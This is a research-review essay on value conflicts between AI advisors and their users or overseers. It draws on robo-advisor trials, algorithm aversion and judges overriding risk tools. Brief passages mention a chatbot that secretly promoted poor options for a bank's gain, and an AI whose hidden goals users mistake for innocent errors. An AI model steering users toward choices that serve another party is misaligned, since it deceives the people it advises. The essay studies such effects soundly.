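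Suppose a jar contains $20 in coins and an advisor profits if the client overestimates the amount. If the client doesn't know about this incentive, the advisor says $22 and she believes it. If the incentive is disclosed, the advisor says $28 and she subtracts $3 to allow for the bias. She then believes $25, so disclosure has increased her error from $2 to $5.

A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined both reasons for the exaggeration in more detail. Later experiments by other researchers have produced mixed results. Some suggest that feedback, penalties and social norms reduce the harmful effects, according to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020). Cain and Banker doubt that the encouraging results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make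 it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. In practice, a doctor with a financial interest in a treatment may sincerely believe in it.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisors who had a reputation to protect but also an incentive to make clients overvalue a particular jar of coins. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisors have to compete for clients.

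Only some of this applies to AI. Software with fixed settings gives the same advice before and after disclosure, so its advice would become more exaggerated only if the company changed the settings or the AI learned to compensate for users' suspicion. But people who discount a human advisor too little may do the same with a machine. In Greubel and colleagues' index-fund experiment, for example, knowing that a bank stood to gain did not reduce the chatbot's influence.

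People can also notice something wrong with an AI without acting on it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback on their answers rated unhelpful assistants as more deceptive and less persuasive than helpful ones, but how much they relied on an assistant did not depend on its quality. According to the paper, when an AI's goals differ from its user's, people may mistake signs of this for innocent errors and not be careful enough. Disclosing the AI's goals could correct that misreading, but users who judge an AI correctly may still follow its advice.

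### Explaining a recommendation

Explaining the reason for each recommendation could help people reject the ones that do not suit them. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, tested this with customers of a large French robo-advisor, a service that recommends investments automatically. The trial lasted 105 days and covered 4,645 contracts for a tax-efficient savings plan.

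Customers answered questions about their finances, plans and attitude to risk, and an algorithm gave each of them a risk profile from 2 to 10. Profile 2 puts 15% of the money in stocks and most of the rest in a fund that protects the capital, while profile 10 puts all of it in stocks. Customers could accept their profile or compare it with the others and choose a different one.

Some customers, chosen at random, saw a chart explaining the recommendation. It showed how people with the same profile typically scored on four points: how long they planned to invest, how likely they were to need the money early, how they felt about risk, and how much they could afford. A customer with profile 9 who hoped to buy a flat in two years might notice that she differed from the typical person with that profile.

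Customers accepted the recommended profile in 55.3% of contracts with the explanation and 54.6% without it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.666). With this many contracts, the trial would probably have detected a change of more than about four percentage points. Among people who chose a different profile, the explanation had no overall effect on whether they moved towards more or less risk, or on how far they moved. Among customers who used a computer and chose a safer profile, those who saw the explanation seemed to make larger changes, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether people had used the service before.

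An explanation could help customers distinguish suitable advice from unsuitable advice without changing how often they accept it. If it persuades 50 customers to reject an unsuitable profile and 50 others to accept a suitable one, the acceptance rate stays the same. This would probably also have changed the direction or size of people's adjustments, and neither changed. But the researchers could not test this directly because their only measure of the right profile for each customer was the algorithm's own questionnaire.

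The trial also left out people who gave up before signing a contract, including any who left because the explanation made them think the service had misunderstood them. The two groups were almost the same size (2,291 and 2,354 contracts), so the explanation probably did not drive many people away.

Customers who rejected their profile chose more risk than the algorithm recommended in 1,645 contracts and less in 448. Of those who rejected profile 8, which is 70% stocks, nearly three-quarters chose the all-stock portfolio. Their usual complaint, if they had one, was that the algorithm was too cautious. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect that many had already decided what they wanted, in which case explaining how the algorithm reached its recommendation would have made little difference.

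Explanations can also make people rely more on bad advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a large experiment in which an AI's explanations increased reliance on both its correct and its incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect answers when the AI gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Explanations may therefore help most when they contain something users can check. An explanation of a risk profile, for example, could give the largest loss the portfolio would have suffered in the past, which a customer can compare with what she could bear to lose.

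### Guaranteeing that an AI respects its users' preferences

A company could go beyond explaining its AI and use formal verification to prove that the AI follows its clients' wishes. Formal verification shows mathematically that software has a certain property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases someone tries. For a robo-advisor, the property could be that it always gives cautious clients low-risk portfolios and offers riskier ones only to clients who say they are comfortable with risk.

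In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000. Participants answered questions about their investment preferences and then decided how much to let an advisor invest. Each had either a human advisor, a robo-advisor with no guarantee, one certified by a well-known testing agency, or one with a mathematical proof that it took account of clients' risk preferences and goals.

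| Advisor | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with no guarantee | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified AI | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Verified AI | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The three AIs did not differ significantly in how much trust or money people gave them. People's answers varied widely and clustered around round numbers, so the medians could differ a lot by chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. People could plausibly have given the verified AI up to about €12,000 more on average than the AI with no guarantee.

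If people distrusted the AI largely because they feared its risk preferences differed from theirs, a proof that it follows its clients' preferences should have increased trust. But participants may not have understood the proof, since the researchers did not explain formal verification at length. They also may not have believed it, because everyone saw the same portfolio whatever preferences they had given. The portfolio included shares and cryptocurrencies as well as government bonds and property funds, so a cautious participant could reasonably have doubted that it matched her preferences.

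People who thought the portfolio was riskier trusted the advisor less (a correlation of −0.48) and invested less (−0.30). This fits the idea that they judged the advisor by its recommendation rather than by the guarantee. It could also be that distrust of the advisor made people see more risk in whatever it offered.

Participants then learned how the investment had performed over five years. Half read that it had gained 10% a year and half that it had lost 3% a year, partly because of market conditions. Trust was about 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss. A single result that depended partly on luck therefore affected trust far more than a proof about the advisor's behaviour did.

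The amount invested cannot show whether people relied on the AI selectively. A better test would show each person a portfolio that either fitted their answers or did not, with and without the guarantee. The guarantee should make people more willing to accept a portfolio that fits and more suspicious of one that does not.

### Letting people modify the result

People may be able to change an AI's answers even if they cannot change its values. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they have even a little control over it.

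In the first of three studies, 288 people predicted how high-school seniors had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average, and earned up to $5 for accuracy. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. A second group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and a third could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

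Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts, and they made better predictions as a result. In the second study, the size of the changes allowed made little difference. In the third, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to use an algorithm again. The researchers conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much.

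The model was designed to forecast accurately, which is also what these participants wanted, so a value mismatch does not explain why they liked being able to make changes. Similarly, if people use an AI more when they can set its attitude to risk, they may like having a setting to change, whether or not it brings the AI's values closer to theirs. An experimenter could test this by giving some users a setting that affects the AI's recommendations but has nothing to do with risk.

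People also did not become more accurate by spotting which forecasts were wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made an algorithm's forecasts worse, and they expected the benefit to come from people using the algorithm at all, especially if a limit on changes kept them from doing much harm. If so, giving people control makes them rely on the algorithm more, but not more selectively. The investors who preferred a trading algorithm they could override may have wanted control for the same reason.

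If an AI and its user differ in risk preference, letting the user make small adjustments may not correct the mismatch. An investor who wants 30% of her money in stocks gains little if she can change a recommendation of 80% by at most 10 percentage points. She might still find the tool more acceptable because she can adjust it, and so end up with 70% of her money in stocks.

### Telling an AI what you want

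Users can describe their preferences to an AI or let it learn from their choices, instead of correcting each recommendation. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an agent given 13 of a person's past choices predicted their later choices slightly better than an agent given their written instructions.

Seeing a person's answers to two of the more difficult questions helped an AI as much as her written instructions did. Seeing her answers to two easy questions raised its match rate by only 3 percentage points. Easy questions are less informative because nearly everyone answers them the same way. For example, if one lottery is better than another in every respect, choosing it doesn't show a person's attitude to risk.

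The problem with the instructions was mainly how people wrote them. When the researchers had an AI describe each person's preferences from the same 13 choices, an agent using that description matched 73% of the person's later choices, about as many as the agent that saw the choices themselves. The AI's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. A company could therefore ask a new user to make a few difficult choices, have an AI describe the attitude to risk those choices suggest, and let the user correct the description.

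It is less clear that a decision maker would recognize a good description, since participants could not reliably pick the agent that matched them better. They also greatly overestimated how much the agents differed. Of these studies' measures, this choice comes closest to a direct test of selective reliance, because the researchers knew which agent fitted each person better. The test was hard, however, because the agents' match rates were usually close, and picking the wrong one often made little difference. People might do better at rejecting an agent that was far too bold or too cautious for them.

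A person's instructions can also conflict with her choices. An agent given her choices and an agent given her instructions made different predictions for about a quarter of the decisions. When given both, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Two people who gave the same information to different AIs could therefore get different decisions about risk. A user who wrote that she wanted to be careful but had made risky choices would need to know which her AI would follow.

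### Choosing from a menu

Clatterbuck and colleagues, writing for the research organization Rethink Priorities, ask how far an AI that acts for its users should copy their attitudes to risk. They compare proxy agents with off-the-shelf tools. A proxy agent tries to take the risks its user would take. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude to risk that its developer has set or tightly limited, and the user chooses among several such tools. Developers can also combine the approaches, for example by building an AI that learns from its user but does not copy reckless behaviour.

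The choice depends partly on why attitudes to risk matter. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious person whose financial advisor makes an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings. The bet pays off, leaving her with slightly more money than a safe investment would have. If she was cautious only to protect her savings, she has lost nothing she values, but if she also cares about not having her money put at risk, the advisor has harmed her.

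Whether advice fits a cautious user depends partly on whether she values caution for its own sake or only as a means to an end. If it is only a means, a bolder tool could suit her, provided that it served her long-term goals. A researcher who compared only the tool's attitude to risk with hers would call its advice a bad fit and wrongly conclude that she should have rejected it.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also doubt that developers can measure an individual's attitude to risk precisely enough to copy it. In Holt and Laury's experiments, people were more cautious when they played for real money than when they imagined doing so. Even which of two people appears more cautious can depend on the method of measurement. Attitudes also vary between areas of life. One study Clatterbuck and colleagues review found correlations of about 0.5 between people's willingness to take risks in areas such as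 health, driving and finance, so attitudes in one area account for only about a quarter of the variation in another.

They therefore favour a simple system. Users rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the developer assigns them to one of five broad classes. An AI that books travel might get the most cautious users to the airport six hours before an international flight, average users three hours before and the boldest one hour before. It could then learn from a user's behaviour and feedback, but would apply what it learned only to travel, because someone who likes to arrive at the last minute may still want their pension invested cautiously.

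A menu can also disclose what each setting means. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an example from the US broker Charles Schwab, which shows how three model portfolios would have performed between 1970 and 2014:

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Value of an initial $10,000 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

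A saver can compare these losses with what she could tolerate, which is easier than judging whether the word "moderate" describes her. The table combines disclosure with adjustment, because she can see what the settings do before she chooses one. However, a future loss could be larger than any in the past. People may also choose the portfolio with the highest final value without imagining how they would feel after losing 44% of their savings.

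Clatterbuck and colleagues did not test their proposal with users. They call for research on how an AI's attitude to risk affects trust and satisfaction, and they accept that some people may be better off with a risk profile different from their own.

An experiment on such a menu could test selective reliance. Researchers would first measure people's tolerance for risk, then randomly give each person an AI that matched it or one that was much bolder or more cautious. Some participants in each group would see what their AI's setting meant. All of them could switch to another setting, because the forecasting studies suggest that control alone makes an algorithm more attractive. If disclosure only makes people wary, it should lead more people to switch in both groups. If it helps them recognize a mismatch, those with an unsuitable AI should switch more often and the others should keep theirs.

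## What does a conflict of values do to human oversight of AI?

Courts, banks and public agencies often let software recommend a decision but leave the final say to a person, who can override the recommendation. An override can correct an error by the software, or it can replace the aims behind the recommendation with the person's own. The number of overrides does not show how often each happens.

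### Different reasons for the same override rate

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool that estimates the chance that a claim is fraudulent and flags every claim above 20%. An official reviews the flagged claims but suspends payments only if the chance is above 40%. By the threshold formula, the tool's 20% threshold implies that missing a fraud is four times as bad as stopping an honest claimant's payments. The official's 40% threshold implies that it is only one and a half times as bad.

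Suppose the tool flags 300 claims in a year and its estimates are calibrated. In 200 of these claims the chance of fraud is between 20% and 40% and averages 30%. In the other 100 it averages 60%. The official believes every estimate, so she lets payments continue on the 200 less suspicious claims, of which 60 are fraudulent and 140 honest:

| Cost ratio | Cost of continuing all 200 payments | Cost of suspending all 200 payments |
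|---|---|---|
| The tool's (1:4) | 60 × 4 = 240 | 140 × 1 = 140 |
| The official's (2:3) | 60 × 3 = 180 | 140 × 2 = 280 |

On balance, her overrides are harmful by the office's standards but beneficial by her own, even though she and the office agree about the odds on every claim.

Other officials could override 200 of the 300 flags for different reasons. One with information missing from the tool's data might pick 200 claims of which only 30 are fraudulent. That is 15%, below the tool's threshold, so her overrides improve decisions even by the office's standards. Another who picked 200 claims at random would let about 80 fraudulent ones through. All three officials override 67% of the flags.

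Auditing every claim would help to tell these officials apart. In other settings nobody can audit every case, because some decisions make it impossible to observe the outcome. If a judge jails a defendant whom a tool recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released.

### Judges and young defendants

In 2002 courts across Virginia began using a tool that predicted which nonviolent offenders would be convicted of another felony within three years. The state wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders by diverting a quarter of nonviolent ones to probation or shorter jail terms. The tool scored people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences on factors such as age, employment and criminal record. It recommended diversion for those with the lowest scores, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

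*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending diversion. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentences, but fewer than half of the people it covered were diverted.

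The researchers also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the tool was introduced. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, while the overall incarceration rate stayed the same. If the tool had helped judges jail the people most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did.

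Part of the reason was how judges treated young people. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants tended to get high scores. The researchers simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation, and compared this with the tool's actual effect on defendants under 23:

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | Actual | If judges had always complied |
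|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

The tool ranked people by their risk of reoffending, while judges also cared about how much punishment each person deserved. Judges changed their sentences only about a quarter as much as the tool's recommendations implied. Stevenson and Doleac connect this with a long tradition of sentencing young people more leniently because they seem less to blame.

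Stevenson and Doleac's study is some of the best field evidence that overseers depart from a machine's advice because their aims differ from its designers'. It isn't conclusive, because a judge who wrongly believed that young people seldom reoffend would have made the same decisions. The tool could not have corrected that belief directly, since it ranked defendants without giving probabilities. Many sentences also came from plea deals, so prosecutors contributed to the leniency. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac call the departures "suggestive of alternative objectives". They also estimate that strictly following the tool's advice would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

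Consistent overrides can reflect a preference that nobody should defend. Judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. An overseer's discretion can protect young people from a rule that ignores blame, but it can also let in racial bias.

The tool's weakness may also explain the disappointing results. Even the best prediction Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Judges seemed to use the tool less over time, perhaps because they learned little from it.

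### Bail decisions with a single aim

Sentencing has several legitimate aims, including punishment and rehabilitation, so a judge can reasonably give a low-risk offender a long sentence. Mistakes are easier to identify when a decision has only one legal aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines bail decisions in a setting where judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

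The researchers developed methods for assessing the accuracy of overrides even though nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

Some judges who seem bad at assessing risk may have been pursuing an aim that the law excludes. Suppose a judge agrees that a 19-year-old is likely to miss his court date but releases him anyway, because he would lose his job if jailed. The study would count her decision as a misjudgment of risk, although she made no error about the risk. Stevenson and Doleac expect that reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions, and argue that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated how often judges misjudge risk.

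Angelova and colleagues show that most judges' overrides fail at the task the law sets, which matters for deciding how much discretion to allow. To show that the judges also misjudged the risk, researchers would need the judges' own estimates of how likely each defendant was to misbehave.

An average across all judges would hide the differences between them. A court that banned overrides would improve the decisions of 90% of judges and worsen those of the other 10%.

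### What judges themselves stand to lose

A judge's decision may also depend on how a mistake would affect her personally. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who goes on to reoffend has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have. A judge who weighs these consequences in effect uses a lower threshold for jail than she would if she thought only about defendants and the public.

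Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow algorithmic recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. The judges' skill and values presumably did not change within a few weeks, so public scrutiny is the likelier cause.

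A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky bail judges during a period when they received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The judges had the same risk predictions with or without the recommendations (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*), so better information cannot account for the change. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation makes some decisions safer for the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

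Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders may have worked in the same way. It could only authorize longer sentences, but sentences got shorter on average after judges started using it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency.

Risk scores may even change what overseers care about. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found that the scores changed how much weight people gave to risk in their decisions. An official's decision threshold may therefore change over a year of using the tool. If she starts to override it less often, she may have learned to trust its accuracy or gradually adopted its priorities.

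### Child-welfare workers and the wrong outcome

Overseers can accept that a tool's predictions are accurate but object that it predicts the wrong thing. *Improving human-AI partnerships in child welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes this objection among child-welfare workers.

A tool might estimate the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years, while a child welfare worker must decide whether the child is in danger this week. A family with a long official record could have a high chance of removal but a low chance of immediate danger. If a manager checked the worker's overrides against later court decisions, the overrides would look like errors even if she had been right about the immediate danger. Workers' accounts can reveal this value mismatch, but not how many overrides it causes.

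*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that researchers must study these decisions in the context of the organizational pressures, time limits and scarce resources that workers face. A worker may leave a high-risk case alone because nobody is free to visit the family. Her override would then reflect neither her values nor her opinion of the tool.

### Professionals overseeing fair and discriminatory AI

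Field studies can rarely measure what overseers value before they see any advice. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, measured this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already taken an addition test and decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

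The researchers randomly assigned each professional a "fair" AI, a "generic" AI or no AI. The generic AI used applicants' gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans, while the fair AI used neither characteristic. Before making any choices, professionals said which characteristics mattered to them and which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those with an AI then saw its preferences laid out in the same way as their own, and the researchers told them whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

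Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They also rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though they had just read how the AIs differed.

These results don't fit well with the idea that people discount advice whenever they learn its values differ from theirs. But opposite reactions could have cancelled out in the overall rates. About half of the professionals said they preferred male applicants and 60% preferred Germans, so some may have welcomed the generic AI's preferences while others resisted them.

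Overseers acted on their own norms. Those who had stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often, and this link was about as strong with either AI as without one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, concludes that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more often when it shared those preferences.

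That pattern does not show that people gave more weight to an AI that shared their preferences. Suppose one manager would choose the man in 60% of pairs without advice, and another in 40%. If an AI recommends the man every time and raises both figures by 5 percentage points, the first manager will agree with it 65% of the time and the second 45%, even though it influenced them equally.

The stated preferences may also have been partly beliefs about performance. The bankers' pay depended on the applicant, so a banker who preferred Germans may have expected them to repay more. Such a banker still discriminates, but a reliable record of who repaid might change his mind, whereas it would not change the mind of a banker who simply liked lending to Germans.

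The professionals somewhat favoured women when they had no AI, but those with the fair AI did not. The report describes the generic AI's effect inconsistently, as a reduced bias against men in one place and a new bias against women in another. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not remove German professionals' bias against them. Human oversight therefore failed to keep the generic AI's discrimination out of the decisions, even though the overseers ignored much of its advice.

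Ignoring the advice also lowered the bankers' returns. Bankers with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid 110 points on average, but they would have received 120 if they had followed its advice. With the fair AI, the figures were 107 and 115. Bankers who rejected the generic AI's advice might have accepted the loss to avoid discriminating, but that reason does not apply to the fair AI.

Thirteen of the professionals were interviewed, and they generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees were a small group of volunteers, but their answers suggest that an overseer at work may apply her employer's values rather than the machine's or her own.

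### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The stated aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely. To the same extent, it must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation.

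Article 14 of the EU AI Act warns about relying too much on a machine but not about rejecting good advice. It does not require overseers to explain their overrides and, beyond its general aim, does not say whose values they should apply. Article 14 alone would not stop a recruiter from overriding a fair AI because she prefers to hire men, although other EU law prohibits that discrimination.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the rule for putting the duty on providers and neglecting design and context as causes of automation bias. For instance, a provider can add a prominent warning to its software, but bank staff can't review applications carefully if the bank allows them only thirty seconds for each. The paper also examines how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias.

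Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Annex III uses include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

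Even then, some systems will be exempt from the requirement for a time. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling that type and model unless it significantly changes the design. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some products if other safety laws protect people at least as well.

### Finding out why an official overrides

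An organization that wants to know why its staff override a tool has to record their reasons as well as their decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend letting overseers justify their overrides and monitoring the final decisions for bias.

In Virginia, such a record could miss cases in which judges rejected the tool's advice. Judges had to give written reasons for any sentence outside the official guidelines. When the tool recommended diversion, both diversion and the usual sentence complied with the guidelines, so a judge could ignore the recommendation and impose the usual sentence without explanation. About 80% of sentences complied with the guidelines, although judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for diversion.

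In the benefits office, a useful record would contain the official's own estimate of the chance of fraud and her reason for the decision. The office would measure her threshold separately by asking her about imaginary claims with known odds. It could ask whether she would suspend payments if 25 out of 100 such claims were fraudulent, then 35, then 45. If she first says yes at 45, her threshold is between 35% and 45%.

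Three officials might all override the flag on a claim that the tool puts at 30%:

| Cause of the override | Official's estimate | Her threshold | Reason she records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | 30% | 40% | Too little evidence to stop a family's income |
| Doubt about the tool | 15% | 20% | The score is too high for people who move often |
| Additional information | 5% | 20% | The claimant has sent the missing payslips |

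If the doubter halves every estimate, she and the official with different values will make identical decisions all year. An audit would find fraud in 60 of the 200 claims they let through, as the tool predicted. That might persuade the doubter but would not change her colleague's mind.

By contrast, the official with additional information would override the tool on some claims with very high scores, and an audit would show that few of the people she let through had committed fraud. The office should let her keep the power to override and consider adding the payslips to the tool's data.

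Written reasons alone are not enough to reveal bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who did not say so. Officials may also write whatever their manager will accept. A recruiter who dislikes foreign applicants is unlikely to say so, and may write that the interview went badly. Comparing her estimates with later outcomes, separately for each group of applicants, could reveal a bias she left out of her written reasons.

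Thresholds measured with imaginary cases can mislead, because people may act differently when the consequences are real, as Holt and Laury found with lotteries. Scores may also change how people weigh risk, so an organization should measure thresholds before introducing a tool and again later. It should collect some of the officials' own estimates before they see the tool's, because an official who has just read "30%" may repeat it.

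Requiring officials to record their reasons can also change their decisions. If they have to explain overriding the tool but not agreeing with it, agreeing becomes the easier choice. An office could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those where the official followed the tool.

### Rejecting sound advice and accepting unsound advice

When overseers' values conflict with an AI's, they may reject advice that would have helped the people it affects. A prejudiced recruiter may override a fair AI, and an official who minds false alarms more than the public does may let too much fraud through.

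Overseers can also accept bad advice because they do not notice a conflict, as many people did in the experiment where a chatbot secretly promoted poor options. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington hiring experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race. When the simulated AI's recommendations were racially biased, participants' choices reflected that bias. Some may not have noticed the bias, while others may have noticed it and assumed that the AI had a good reason.

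A general warning about automation bias may make staff warier of all AI recommendations, so they reject more of the fair ones as well as more of the unfair ones.

Overseers who share a machine's values will probably reject less of its sound advice, but they are also less likely to notice when those values lead to bad advice. A recruiter who prefers men will see nothing odd in a mostly male list of recommended candidates. A reviewer with different values is more likely to question the list, and may be worth the extra disagreements. An organization could use both kinds of reviewer and examine the cases where they disagree.

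### Who should decide which values govern

A decision that mainly affects the person making it should usually follow that person's values. An investor who loses sleep over her savings can reasonably refuse a risk that her bank's software would take. An official who reviews other people's benefit claims has a weaker case for using her own threshold, because the claimants did not choose her and identical claims could be treated differently depending on which official reviewed them.

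That is a reason for a publicly accountable body to set the threshold, but a tool's cutoff does not always reflect a deliberate choice about values. Virginia's commission picked the cutoff that would identify the 25% of defendants with the lowest risk, because lawmakers had set that target to free prison beds. They did not arrive at it by weighing the harm of a needless prison term against the harm of a new crime. A judge who departed from the recommendation was therefore not necessarily rejecting a balance the public had chosen.

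Legislators also cannot foresee every case, which is partly why they give judges discretion. The leniency towards young defendants reflected a view of blame that the tool left out. If officials had had to follow the tool, this omission would have been harder to notice and many more young people would have gone to prison.

The accountable body could decide how serious each kind of error is, while officials judge the facts of each case and record any objection to that weighting. If the benefits office found that most of its officials had a threshold near 40%, it could reconsider whether 20% was right. It might keep 20%, but it would have to defend the choice openly instead of leaving it inside the software. Some values would remain outside everyone's discretion; for example, neither an employer nor its recruiters may decide that men deserve an advantage.

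Setting a threshold does not ensure that officials will use it. Stevenson and Doleac argue that risk scores are unlikely to lead to reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommendations. But penalizing every override would also discourage the 10% of bail judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm. A court could instead compare judges' overrides with later outcomes and restrict the discretion only of judges who repeatedly do worse than the tool. It would first need to check whether those judges were pursuing the goal the tool was designed for.
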